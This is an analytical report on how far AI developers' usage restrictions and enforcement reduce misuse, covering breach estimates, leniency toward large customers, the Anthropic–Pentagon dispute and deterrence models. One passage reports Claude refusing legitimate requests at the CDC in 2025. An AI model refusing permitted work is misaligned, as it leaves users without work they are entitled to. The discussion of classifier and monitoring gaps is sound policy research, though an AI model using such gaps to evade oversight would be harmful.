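Suppose a developer finds 40 breaches in a year, and journalists, researchers and other companies find ten. If the developer had already found eight of those ten, it is catching about 80% of breaches, and the estimated total is 50. If it had found only two, it is catching about 20%, and the estimated total is 200. The number of known breaches is similar in both cases (42 and 48), but the estimated number of undiscovered ones rises from about eight to about 152.

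No developer publishes the overlap between the operations it finds itself and those that outsiders report to it. Two of the nine influence operations that Anthropic has reported were first flagged by outside tips, but readers would also need to know how many outside tips concerned operations that Anthropic had already found. A developer could easily record this by noting, whenever a tip arrives, whether it is investigating or has investigated the same people.

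The method assumes that a breach found by one side is no more likely to be found by the other. But large and careless operations are easier for both sides to find, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out breaches that neither side can observe, such as a nurse approving drafts unread.

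## Why developers may not enforce terms against valuable customers

Some breaches are missing from the public record because the developer knew about them and did nothing. A developer has little reason to overlook a breach by someone who pays $20 a month, but it may hesitate to enforce its terms against a customer that brings in tens of millions of dollars a year.

### What enforcement costs a developer

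Suppose a developer that cares only about money learns that a large customer is breaking its usage policy. If it cuts the customer off, it loses the profit margin on that customer. It may also suffer retaliation, such as a lawsuit or the loss of the customer's business partners. If it does nothing, it loses money only if someone exposes the breach. Enforcement pays when

*p* × *L* > *M* + *R*

where *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* the resulting loss, *M* the lost margin and *R* the expected cost of retaliation.

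Suppose a customer's margin is $50 million, the chance of exposure is 5%, exposure would cost $200 million, and the customer would not retaliate. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million, so the developer is $40 million better off not enforcing the policy. It would enforce only if the chance of exposure were above 25%. The same developer would cut off a customer worth $1 million, because the expected cost of doing nothing would exceed that customer's value.

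Overall enforcement figures can hide leniency toward large customers. A developer that suspends 1,000 small violators and spares three large ones has acted against 99.7% of the violators it found, even if those three account for most of the harm.

Outside pressure can make inaction more expensive, as in these invented variations on the example:

| Situation | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Certain cost of inaction | Expected cost of inaction |
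|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 5% | $200 million | – | $10 million |
| Public promise to suspend violators | 5% | $600 million | – | $30 million |
| Legal duty, with inspections and fines | 20% | $500 million | – | $100 million |
| Employees who would resign | 5% | $200 million | $45 million | $55 million |

A public promise makes exposure more damaging because the developer looks dishonest as well as lax. In this example, the promise alone does not make enforcement worthwhile, but it would if a leak were likely enough to raise the chance of exposure to 10%, because the expected cost of inaction would then be $60 million.

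A legal duty helps only if the penalty is large enough. California's fine for failing to revoke a licence would be only about $1.8 million a year.

Employees can leak, but they can also put pressure on a developer by protesting or resigning, which can work even if the public never finds out. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

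The threat of retaliation, by contrast, discourages enforcement. If retaliation would cost the developer a further $100 million, enforcement would cost $150 million in total, and inaction would be cheaper in every row of the table.

### Facebook's app developers

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that when outside developers violated Facebook's platform policies, the speed and severity of Facebook's response depended partly on the financial benefit it expected from the developer. Developers had to accept these policies before their apps could collect Facebook users' data. Facebook settled for $5 billion without admitting the allegations. No court tested them, but the FTC had investigated for more than a year before making them.

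The FTC could seek such a large penalty for lax enforcement, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, because the company was already under a 2012 order to run a reasonable privacy program. When Facebook punished an app developer, the settlement also allowed it to consider only the seriousness of the violation, the developer's record and the law. An AI developer could adopt the same rule voluntarily and keep its sales staff out of enforcement decisions.

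The FTC opened its investigation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had built a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, violating Facebook's policies.

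The Guardian reported on the transfer in December 2015. Facebook removed the app and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data. It did not suspend Cambridge Analytica until March 2018, just before The New York Times and The Observer published a former employee's account. The Times reported that copies of the data still existed.

Facebook accepted a signed statement from Cambridge Analytica, which was much easier than an inspection, and for two years little happened to make it regret the choice. There is no good evidence that Facebook spared the firm because of its value as a customer. The case is better evidence that a company may underestimate the loss from exposure, which in the model has the same effect as a small *L*.

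### Meta's high-spending advertisers

Meta's treatment of advertisers provides more direct evidence about valuable customers. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (November 2025) cites a 2024 internal document stating that Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Other internal documents indicated that some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

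The documents also contained a comparison much like the one in the model. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam advertising, but it was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. According to one document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach. He called one internal estimate, that about 10% of revenue came from scams and banned goods, rough and overly inclusive. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta could have achieved that decline by removing many small advertisers while still treating big spenders leniently.

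Nobody has published comparable documents from an AI developer. Microsoft acted against the Israeli intelligence unit only after journalists had exposed the matter, when doing nothing could no longer keep it quiet.

A developer could provide better evidence that it enforces its terms by publishing how it responds to confirmed breaches by customers of different sizes. Suppose it suspended 27 of 30 small customers but only 2 of 10 large ones. The large customers might have committed milder breaches, so an outside reviewer should compare cases of similar severity. Any remaining gap would be a good reason to give the policy less credit for large customers.

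### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main counterexample. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

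In fall 2025 the two sides discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

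On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a phase-out of up to six months for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the government had previously used the law behind the designation against suppliers, such as Huawei, that were linked to foreign adversaries.

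The retaliation threatened far more money than the contract was worth. The contract could bring in at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic had an interest in stressing the damage in court, but also in reassuring customers. Amodei (2026) told them in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them.

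Suppose the refusal put $1 billion of profit at risk. If there were a 5% chance of the public learning that the company had given in, a company that cared only about money would refuse only if exposure would cost it more than $20 billion. But the press had been covering the negotiations since January, so the chance of exposure was close to 100%, and the loss would have to exceed only about $1 billion. Anthropic had built its reputation on limits of this kind, and told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

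The refusal also brought some benefits. Downloads of the Claude app passed ChatGPT's for the first time after the Pentagon's decision, according to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic could not have counted on this, and it later warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, Business Standard, 2026). The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a large financial risk to keep a term, but it cannot show how much of the motive was principle and how much was reputation.

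### Two courts and two designations

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation and the wider bans. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that the government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei a revised contract and said, "I think we are very close here". In April several agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

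The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review that designation. The court refused to suspend it in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. According to C4ISRNet's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation.

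The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the law refers to acts such as sabotaging a system or otherwise manipulating it to deny or disrupt its operation. The majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their neutral dictionary meanings, so Anthropic's actions count regardless of its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

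Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, shares her concern. If the ruling stands, it raises the expected harm from retaliation for every developer that sells to the Pentagon, most of all for those that take their own terms seriously.

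As of early December 2026, the second designation remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Judge Lin's August ruling struck down the first designation and the wider bans, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Neither court has required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that a government lawyer said it intended to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by September 30.

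### Should a supplier limit lawful operations?

Part of the Pentagon's argument is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces within the law, but do not elect the executives of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

There is also the practical argument that a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. The D.C. Circuit majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

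Some of the practical risk is smaller than it sounds because, according to undisputed evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic could not access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A model can still refuse a legitimate request because of its training. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, which should catch many such refusals but perhaps not the rare ones that matter most.

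The democratic argument depends on how well the law covers the uses in question. Rosen notes that the Pentagon's requirement to test autonomous weapons rigorously is an internal directive, not a statute, so the department can change it without Congress. The law on domestic surveillance with AI also has gaps. "All lawful uses" therefore includes uses that lawmakers may never have considered. Rosen nevertheless concludes that contracts cannot replace public rules for military AI. That seems right, since a company can change its policy even more easily than the Pentagon can change a directive.

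These arguments give the Pentagon a good reason to prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions. They are a much weaker reason to penalize Anthropic beyond the contract, because the Pentagon could have ended the relationship, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer replied that the issue was trust and that Anthropic might add "new red lines".

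### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The company accepted use for "any lawful purposes" but also negotiated safeguards. The full contract is not public, so the comparison below relies on Rosen's account of what OpenAI reportedly obtained.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's reported terms |
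|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with some exclusions | Any lawful purpose |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Prohibited | The model may not direct them |
| Mass surveillance of foreigners | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Supplier's view of the use | No direct view | Cleared engineers work inside the Pentagon |
| Where the model runs | Pentagon systems, through partners | Cloud only |

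If OpenAI's restrictions forbid only surveillance that is already illegal, they add nothing to the law except a possible claim for breach of contract. If they also forbid some lawful surveillance, it is unclear why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor that had just won the Pentagon's business.

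OpenAI's last two safeguards could do more than a stronger prohibition. Engineers inside the Pentagon may notice a forbidden use, and a model that runs only in the cloud is harder to build into a weapon that must work without a connection. Much depends on whether the engineers can see operational use and may report it to OpenAI, and whether OpenAI can then suspend access.

Less is known about other suppliers. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts within 180 days, so developers signing new contracts should expect the same demand. He told Anthropic that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised the same concerns. He made that claim while negotiating, and it does not rule out side agreements like OpenAI's. Some people at rival companies did share Anthropic's concerns. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC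 v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity.

### What a restriction is worth if the customer can switch

After Google left Project Maven, the military continued the program with other suppliers, including Palantir, and kept using AI to find targets.

In a safety case for Claude, Anthropic could argue that the Pentagon no longer uses the model for a forbidden purpose because it no longer uses it at all. But this would not show that autonomous weapons or mass surveillance had become less likely. The overall risk could even rise if the replacement model is less reliable.

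A restriction prevents more harm if the alternatives are clearly worse or take time to install. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, which suggests that he did not regard other models as perfect substitutes. The six-month phase-out also suggests that switching was slow, although its length may partly reflect both sides' wish for an orderly transition. Even so, a delay of a few months is a modest benefit when the harm could continue for years.

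Refusing a customer can also influence its other suppliers. OpenAI's reported safeguards address the same two subjects as Anthropic's prohibitions, and Anthropic's public stand may have made them easier to obtain. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, the customer could not avoid them by switching suppliers. The Pentagon's standard clause is designed to produce the opposite result, and the designation gives other developers a reason to accept it.

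### Keeping a term and punishing a breach

Refusing to remove two sentences from a contract, as Anthropic did, is very different from catching a customer who accepts those sentences and then ignores them.

The Pentagon asked openly for the change, so Anthropic did not have to detect anything. A customer that breaks a rule has good reason to hide it, and Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified networks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If the Pentagon had accepted both prohibitions and one of its offices had then broken either, Anthropic would probably not have known.

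Even asking how a customer uses a model can hurt a developer. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael's memorandum cited this as further evidence of the company's hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A developer with no logs has to rely on such questions, but may decide not to ask them after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

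A developer also has less financial reason to enforce its terms when a breach is hidden. Anthropic's choice was public, so giving in would have damaged its reputation immediately. The chance that a hidden breach is exposed may be 5% or less, and the developer can tell itself that the evidence is incomplete. A company could sincerely refuse to weaken its policy and still be slow to investigate its largest customer.

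Better evidence would be an example of a developer finding a hidden breach by a major customer, acting before any outsider knew, and giving up substantial revenue as a result. Anthropic's bans on accounts it linked to Alibaba do not qualify, because they also protected its own models from a competitor. Until a developer documents such an example, a safety case can cite the Pentagon dispute as evidence that Anthropic will keep a restriction in its contracts under pressure, but not as evidence of how often it would detect or punish a breach.

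## Estimating how much risk a usage restriction removes

Anthropic kept two prohibitions in its contracts at considerable cost, but a safety case also needs an estimate of how much harm such terms prevent. Developers do not appear to have published the data needed to make that estimate. A worked example with invented numbers can show what the estimate depends on and what a developer would have to measure.

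### Three kinds of user

Suppose people would use a model in prohibited ways 1,000 times a year if it had no usage terms. Careless users account for 700 of those uses. They mean no harm and may not know the rule, like a software firm that sends patients AI-written advice without a clinician's review. Opportunistic users account for 250. They break a rule when it benefits them and nobody seems to be watching, like a shop that posts fake reviews. Determined users account for the other 50. They have a harmful goal, such as making a weapon, and expect others to try to stop them.

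In the table, "monitoring" includes the response to whatever the developer detects. All the inputs are invented, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Careless | Opportunistic | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses a year without terms (invented) | 700 | 250 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share that terms stop (invented) | 80% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Uses left after terms | 140 | 175 | 50 | 365 |
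| Share of the rest that monitoring stops (invented) | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Uses left after both | 70 | 105 | 45 | 220 |
| Harm per use (invented) | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | – |
| Harm without terms | 700 | 1,250 | 50,000 | 51,950 |
| Harm after terms | 140 | 875 | 50,000 | 51,015 |
| Harm after both | 70 | 525 | 45,000 | 45,595 |

Terms and monitoring together cut the number of prohibited uses by 78%, but expected harm by only about 12%. Terms alone cut expected harm by less than 2%.

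The gap arises because terms work best on the people who do the least damage. The 635 uses that terms stop would together have caused 935 units of harm, less than a single determined use causes. Most of the 12% comes from monitoring, which stops five determined uses. An analyst who reduced the expected harm by 63.5% because terms stop 63.5% of prohibited uses would overstate the terms' value by a factor of about 35.

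*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) supports weighting uses by harm. It argues that misuse thresholds should be based on expected harm and that risk models should separate the harm AI adds from the harm people would do without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine such models from the numbers of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. It advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, and invented figures warrant even more caution.

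### When careless use does the damage

The weight of 1,000 suits a model that could help someone kill many people, but it is far too large for a product that drafts replies to patients or ranks job applicants. A patient who takes the wrong dose is harmed equally whether the software firm forgot to have a clinician review the reply or skipped the review to save money. A firm that hides the omission may do more damage because the omission continues for longer, but the number of patients the firm serves limits the total harm.

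With weights of 1, 2 and 5 (also invented), the harm without terms is 1,450 units. Terms alone bring it down to 740, a reduction of 49%, and adding monitoring brings it down to 505, a reduction of 65%. The 65% is probably too high for the medical rule, because the developer can't tell from its traffic that a review is missing. Even 49% would be substantial credit for a contract term, if the developer could show that terms stop 80% of careless uses.

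### What research on deterrence supports

The estimated risk from each group is the number of uses multiplied by the harm per use and by the share of uses that gets past each measure. This is the layer-of-protection formula. Economists and criminologists have good reasons for using a similar structure.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offense if it promises more than the alternatives. The number of offenses depends on

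*O* = *O*(*p*, *f*, *u*)

where *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* the punishment and *u* everything else, including legal income and willingness to break the law. These values differ from person to person, which is why the estimate needs separate groups. A term that nobody enforces can work only through *u*, by telling people about a rule that they are willing to follow. Monitoring raises *p*, and suspension supplies *f*.

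Doubling either the chance of losing an account or the account's value doubles a user's expected loss. In Becker's model, people who are indifferent to risk respond equally to both changes, while those who like risk respond more to the higher chance and those who dislike it respond more to the heavier penalty. A developer therefore cannot decide from theory alone whether to spend money on detection or on harsher penalties.

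In *Deterrence*, a review of research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In one randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. By contrast, a careful study in Florida found no clear drop in offending at age 18, when penalties rise sharply.

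Nagin also points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, that prosecutors bring a case, that a court convicts and that it imposes a penalty, each conditional on the steps before it. For a usage policy, the steps might be flagging a violation, investigating it, confirming it and suspending the account. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the developer suspends only 41% of violators.

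This research supports the form of the estimate better than it supports any particular percentage. Most of it concerns ordinary crime, and the effect of policing varies by offense. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, and a lot of AI misuse is more like fraud than robbery. Monitoring also deters people only if being caught has consequences for them. A person who can replace a banned account in an hour has little to fear, which is why the estimate includes only a 10% reduction in determined uses from monitoring.

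Deployers are mostly companies, and the evidence on companies is less clear. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly deterred companies when used alone, and it did not do so consistently, while combinations of measures did. The paper recommends regular inspections along with cooperation or education. Regulators have powers that an AI developer lacks, but the finding is a reason to estimate that a usage restriction removes more risk when guidance and inspections accompany it.

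*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024), which combines randomized trials of messages to taxpayers, offers a rough check on the invented 80%. About 25% of people who received no message complied. A reminder raised this by 2.7 percentage points, and a warning about audits or fines added another 3.2, bringing compliance to about 31%. The messages therefore changed the behavior of roughly 8% of the people who would otherwise not have complied. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers found signs of selective reporting.

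More than half of the estimates came from people already late with their taxes, who presumably knew they owed money. A usage policy may tell a careless firm about a rule for the first time, so it could well do better than 8%. But if terms stopped only 8% of careless and opportunistic uses, their credit in the medical example would fall from 49% to under 7%. A developer that claims 80% should have a trial to support it.

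### Losses on the way to the user

So far we have assumed that every user receives the terms. If a term has a 90% chance of being passed on at each of three links between the developer and the user, it reaches about 73% of users (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the other 27% behave as if it did not exist.

| Share of expected harm removed (all inputs invented except the 8%) | Mass-casualty misuse (weights 1, 5, 1,000) | Medical advice or hiring (weights 1, 2, 5) |
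|---|---|---|
| Terms alone | 1.8% | 49% |
| Terms and monitoring | 12% | 65% |
| Terms alone, reaching 73% of users | 1.3% | 36% |
| Terms alone, stopping 8% of careless and opportunistic uses | 0.3% | 7% |

Data on public models suggest that 90% is not pessimistic. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between a parent model and a model derived from it, and found a different licence in 14.98% of them. At that rate, about 61% of models would still have the original licence after three links. This is only a rough guide, because not every change removes a restriction. But when the licence for Google's Gemma changed, it was most often replaced by the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which restricts use.

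Using one survival rate for every link can also mislead. In their audit of notices in permissive licences, Jewitt and colleagues found that 27.59% of models kept a dataset's notice, while 5.75% of applications kept a model's notice. Survival may be lowest at the last link, from model to application, which the developer is least able to see.

The firms that drop a term are probably not typical either. If they make up 27% of users but account for half of the prohibited uses in each group, the term applies to only the other half. In the medical example, the risk reduction credited to the term then falls to about 24%.

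### When one missed signal defeats every response

A developer might list a ban, an audit and a lawsuit as three separate controls, and multiplying their failure rates makes the list look impressive. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a single safeguard has a 1% chance of failing, while several independent safeguards can reduce the chance that they all fail to one in ten billion.

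A ban, an audit and a lawsuit are not independent controls if the same classifier triggers all three. Suppose the classifier flags 40% of violations, and each response then stops half of the flagged violations. Each response alone stops 20% of all violations and misses 80%. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 and conclude that 51% of violations get past all three responses and the other 49% are stopped, even though the classifier flags only 40%.

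The classifier flags 40% of violations, and the other 60% never trigger any response. One in eight flagged violations gets past all three responses, so the developer stops 0.4 × 0.875, or 35%, of violations. Adding more responses could not raise this above 40%, but a better classifier or an independent source of tips would raise that limit.

Using a second AI model to recheck the traffic may help less than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models grow more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. A human reviewer who reads only what the classifier flagged never sees the violations it missed.

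Commercial pressure can also cause several enforcement measures to fail together, because a developer that is reluctant to lose a large customer may decline to ban, audit or sue it.

### Which inputs a developer could measure

Automated tools cannot supply most of these inputs. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) explains that scanning code can reveal that a program uses a model but may not reveal how the program uses it. A developer can learn more by testing its own customers and staff.

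A developer could send a plain reminder of one rule to a random half of its deployers and later compare compliance in the two groups. It would need about 4,200 deployers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the plain reminders in the tax trials. If the notice also warned of audits or suspension and worked as well as the tax warnings, about 900 in each group would be enough. Either trial would measure only the notice's effect, because both groups have already accepted the rule. To measure the effect of a rule itself, the developer could introduce a new, low-stakes one to half of its deployers a few months before the rest.

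Search companies have run large tests of this kind on people looking for child sexual abuse material. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, found that a revised warning reduced further such searches in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one. They also describe an evaluation on Pornhub in which 82% of users who saw a warning did not search for such material again in that session. Although close to the invented 80%, that figure includes people who would have stopped anyway, so a safety case needs the difference from a comparison group instead.

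The estimate also depends on which outcome the developer measures. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on a search engine for the anonymous Tor network. The share of warned searches that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. This increase is worthwhile, but a click does not show that someone stopped searching. The researchers also note that threats of detection are less credible where users are hard to trace, so a trial on registered companies would provide little evidence about people with disposable accounts.

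The developer's staff could buy deployers' products as ordinary customers, read the contract and check whether the product follows the rules. If the restriction appeared in 44 of 60 randomly chosen contracts, the developer could be 95% confident that the true share was between about 61% and 83%. Test purchases work for a public chatbot, but hospital software is rarely on open sale.

For a sampled audit of hospital software, auditors would have to visit deployers chosen at random. If 12 of 100 skipped the required clinician review, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 20%. That is the rate with the restriction in force, so the developer still needs a comparison group to estimate how many more deployers would skip the review without it.

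**Seeded violations.** Violations planted to test a developer's monitoring can also test its response if staff follow each one to the end and record whether the classifier flagged it, whether anyone investigated and how long the suspension took. With the rates in the last example, 200 seeded violations would produce about 80 flags and 70 successful responses. The analyst who multiplied the three failure rates would have predicted 98 successful responses. Comparing 70 with 98 reveals a shared failure that separate tests of the ban and the audit would miss. Some of the seeded violations should imitate disguised requests, or the results will apply only to careless users.

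None of these methods can establish how many determined users there are or how much harm one of them would do. Both have to be guessed, and the guesses can largely determine the result. In the first example, lowering the assumed number of determined users from 50 a year to five would raise the share of harm removed by terms alone from 1.8% to 13%, even though the terms would stop the same uses. A safety case should therefore present a range and identify who chose the values.

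### What a reviewer should require

Where evidence for an input is missing, the reviewer should set the share of uses stopped to zero and see whether the safety case still holds. Before allowing any credit, the reviewer should ask for:

- a definition of a breach that two people would apply in the same way, and an estimate of expected harm for each group of users;
- the share of contracts that contain the restriction, from a random sample that includes the last link before the user;
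- a comparison showing that the term changed behavior, with the margin of error;
- results from seeded violations, including disguised ones, with the time from violation to suspension;
- a list of the signals and decisions that each response depends on, with credit given only once for responses that share them;
- a record of what the developer did about confirmed breaches, broken down by the size of the customer.
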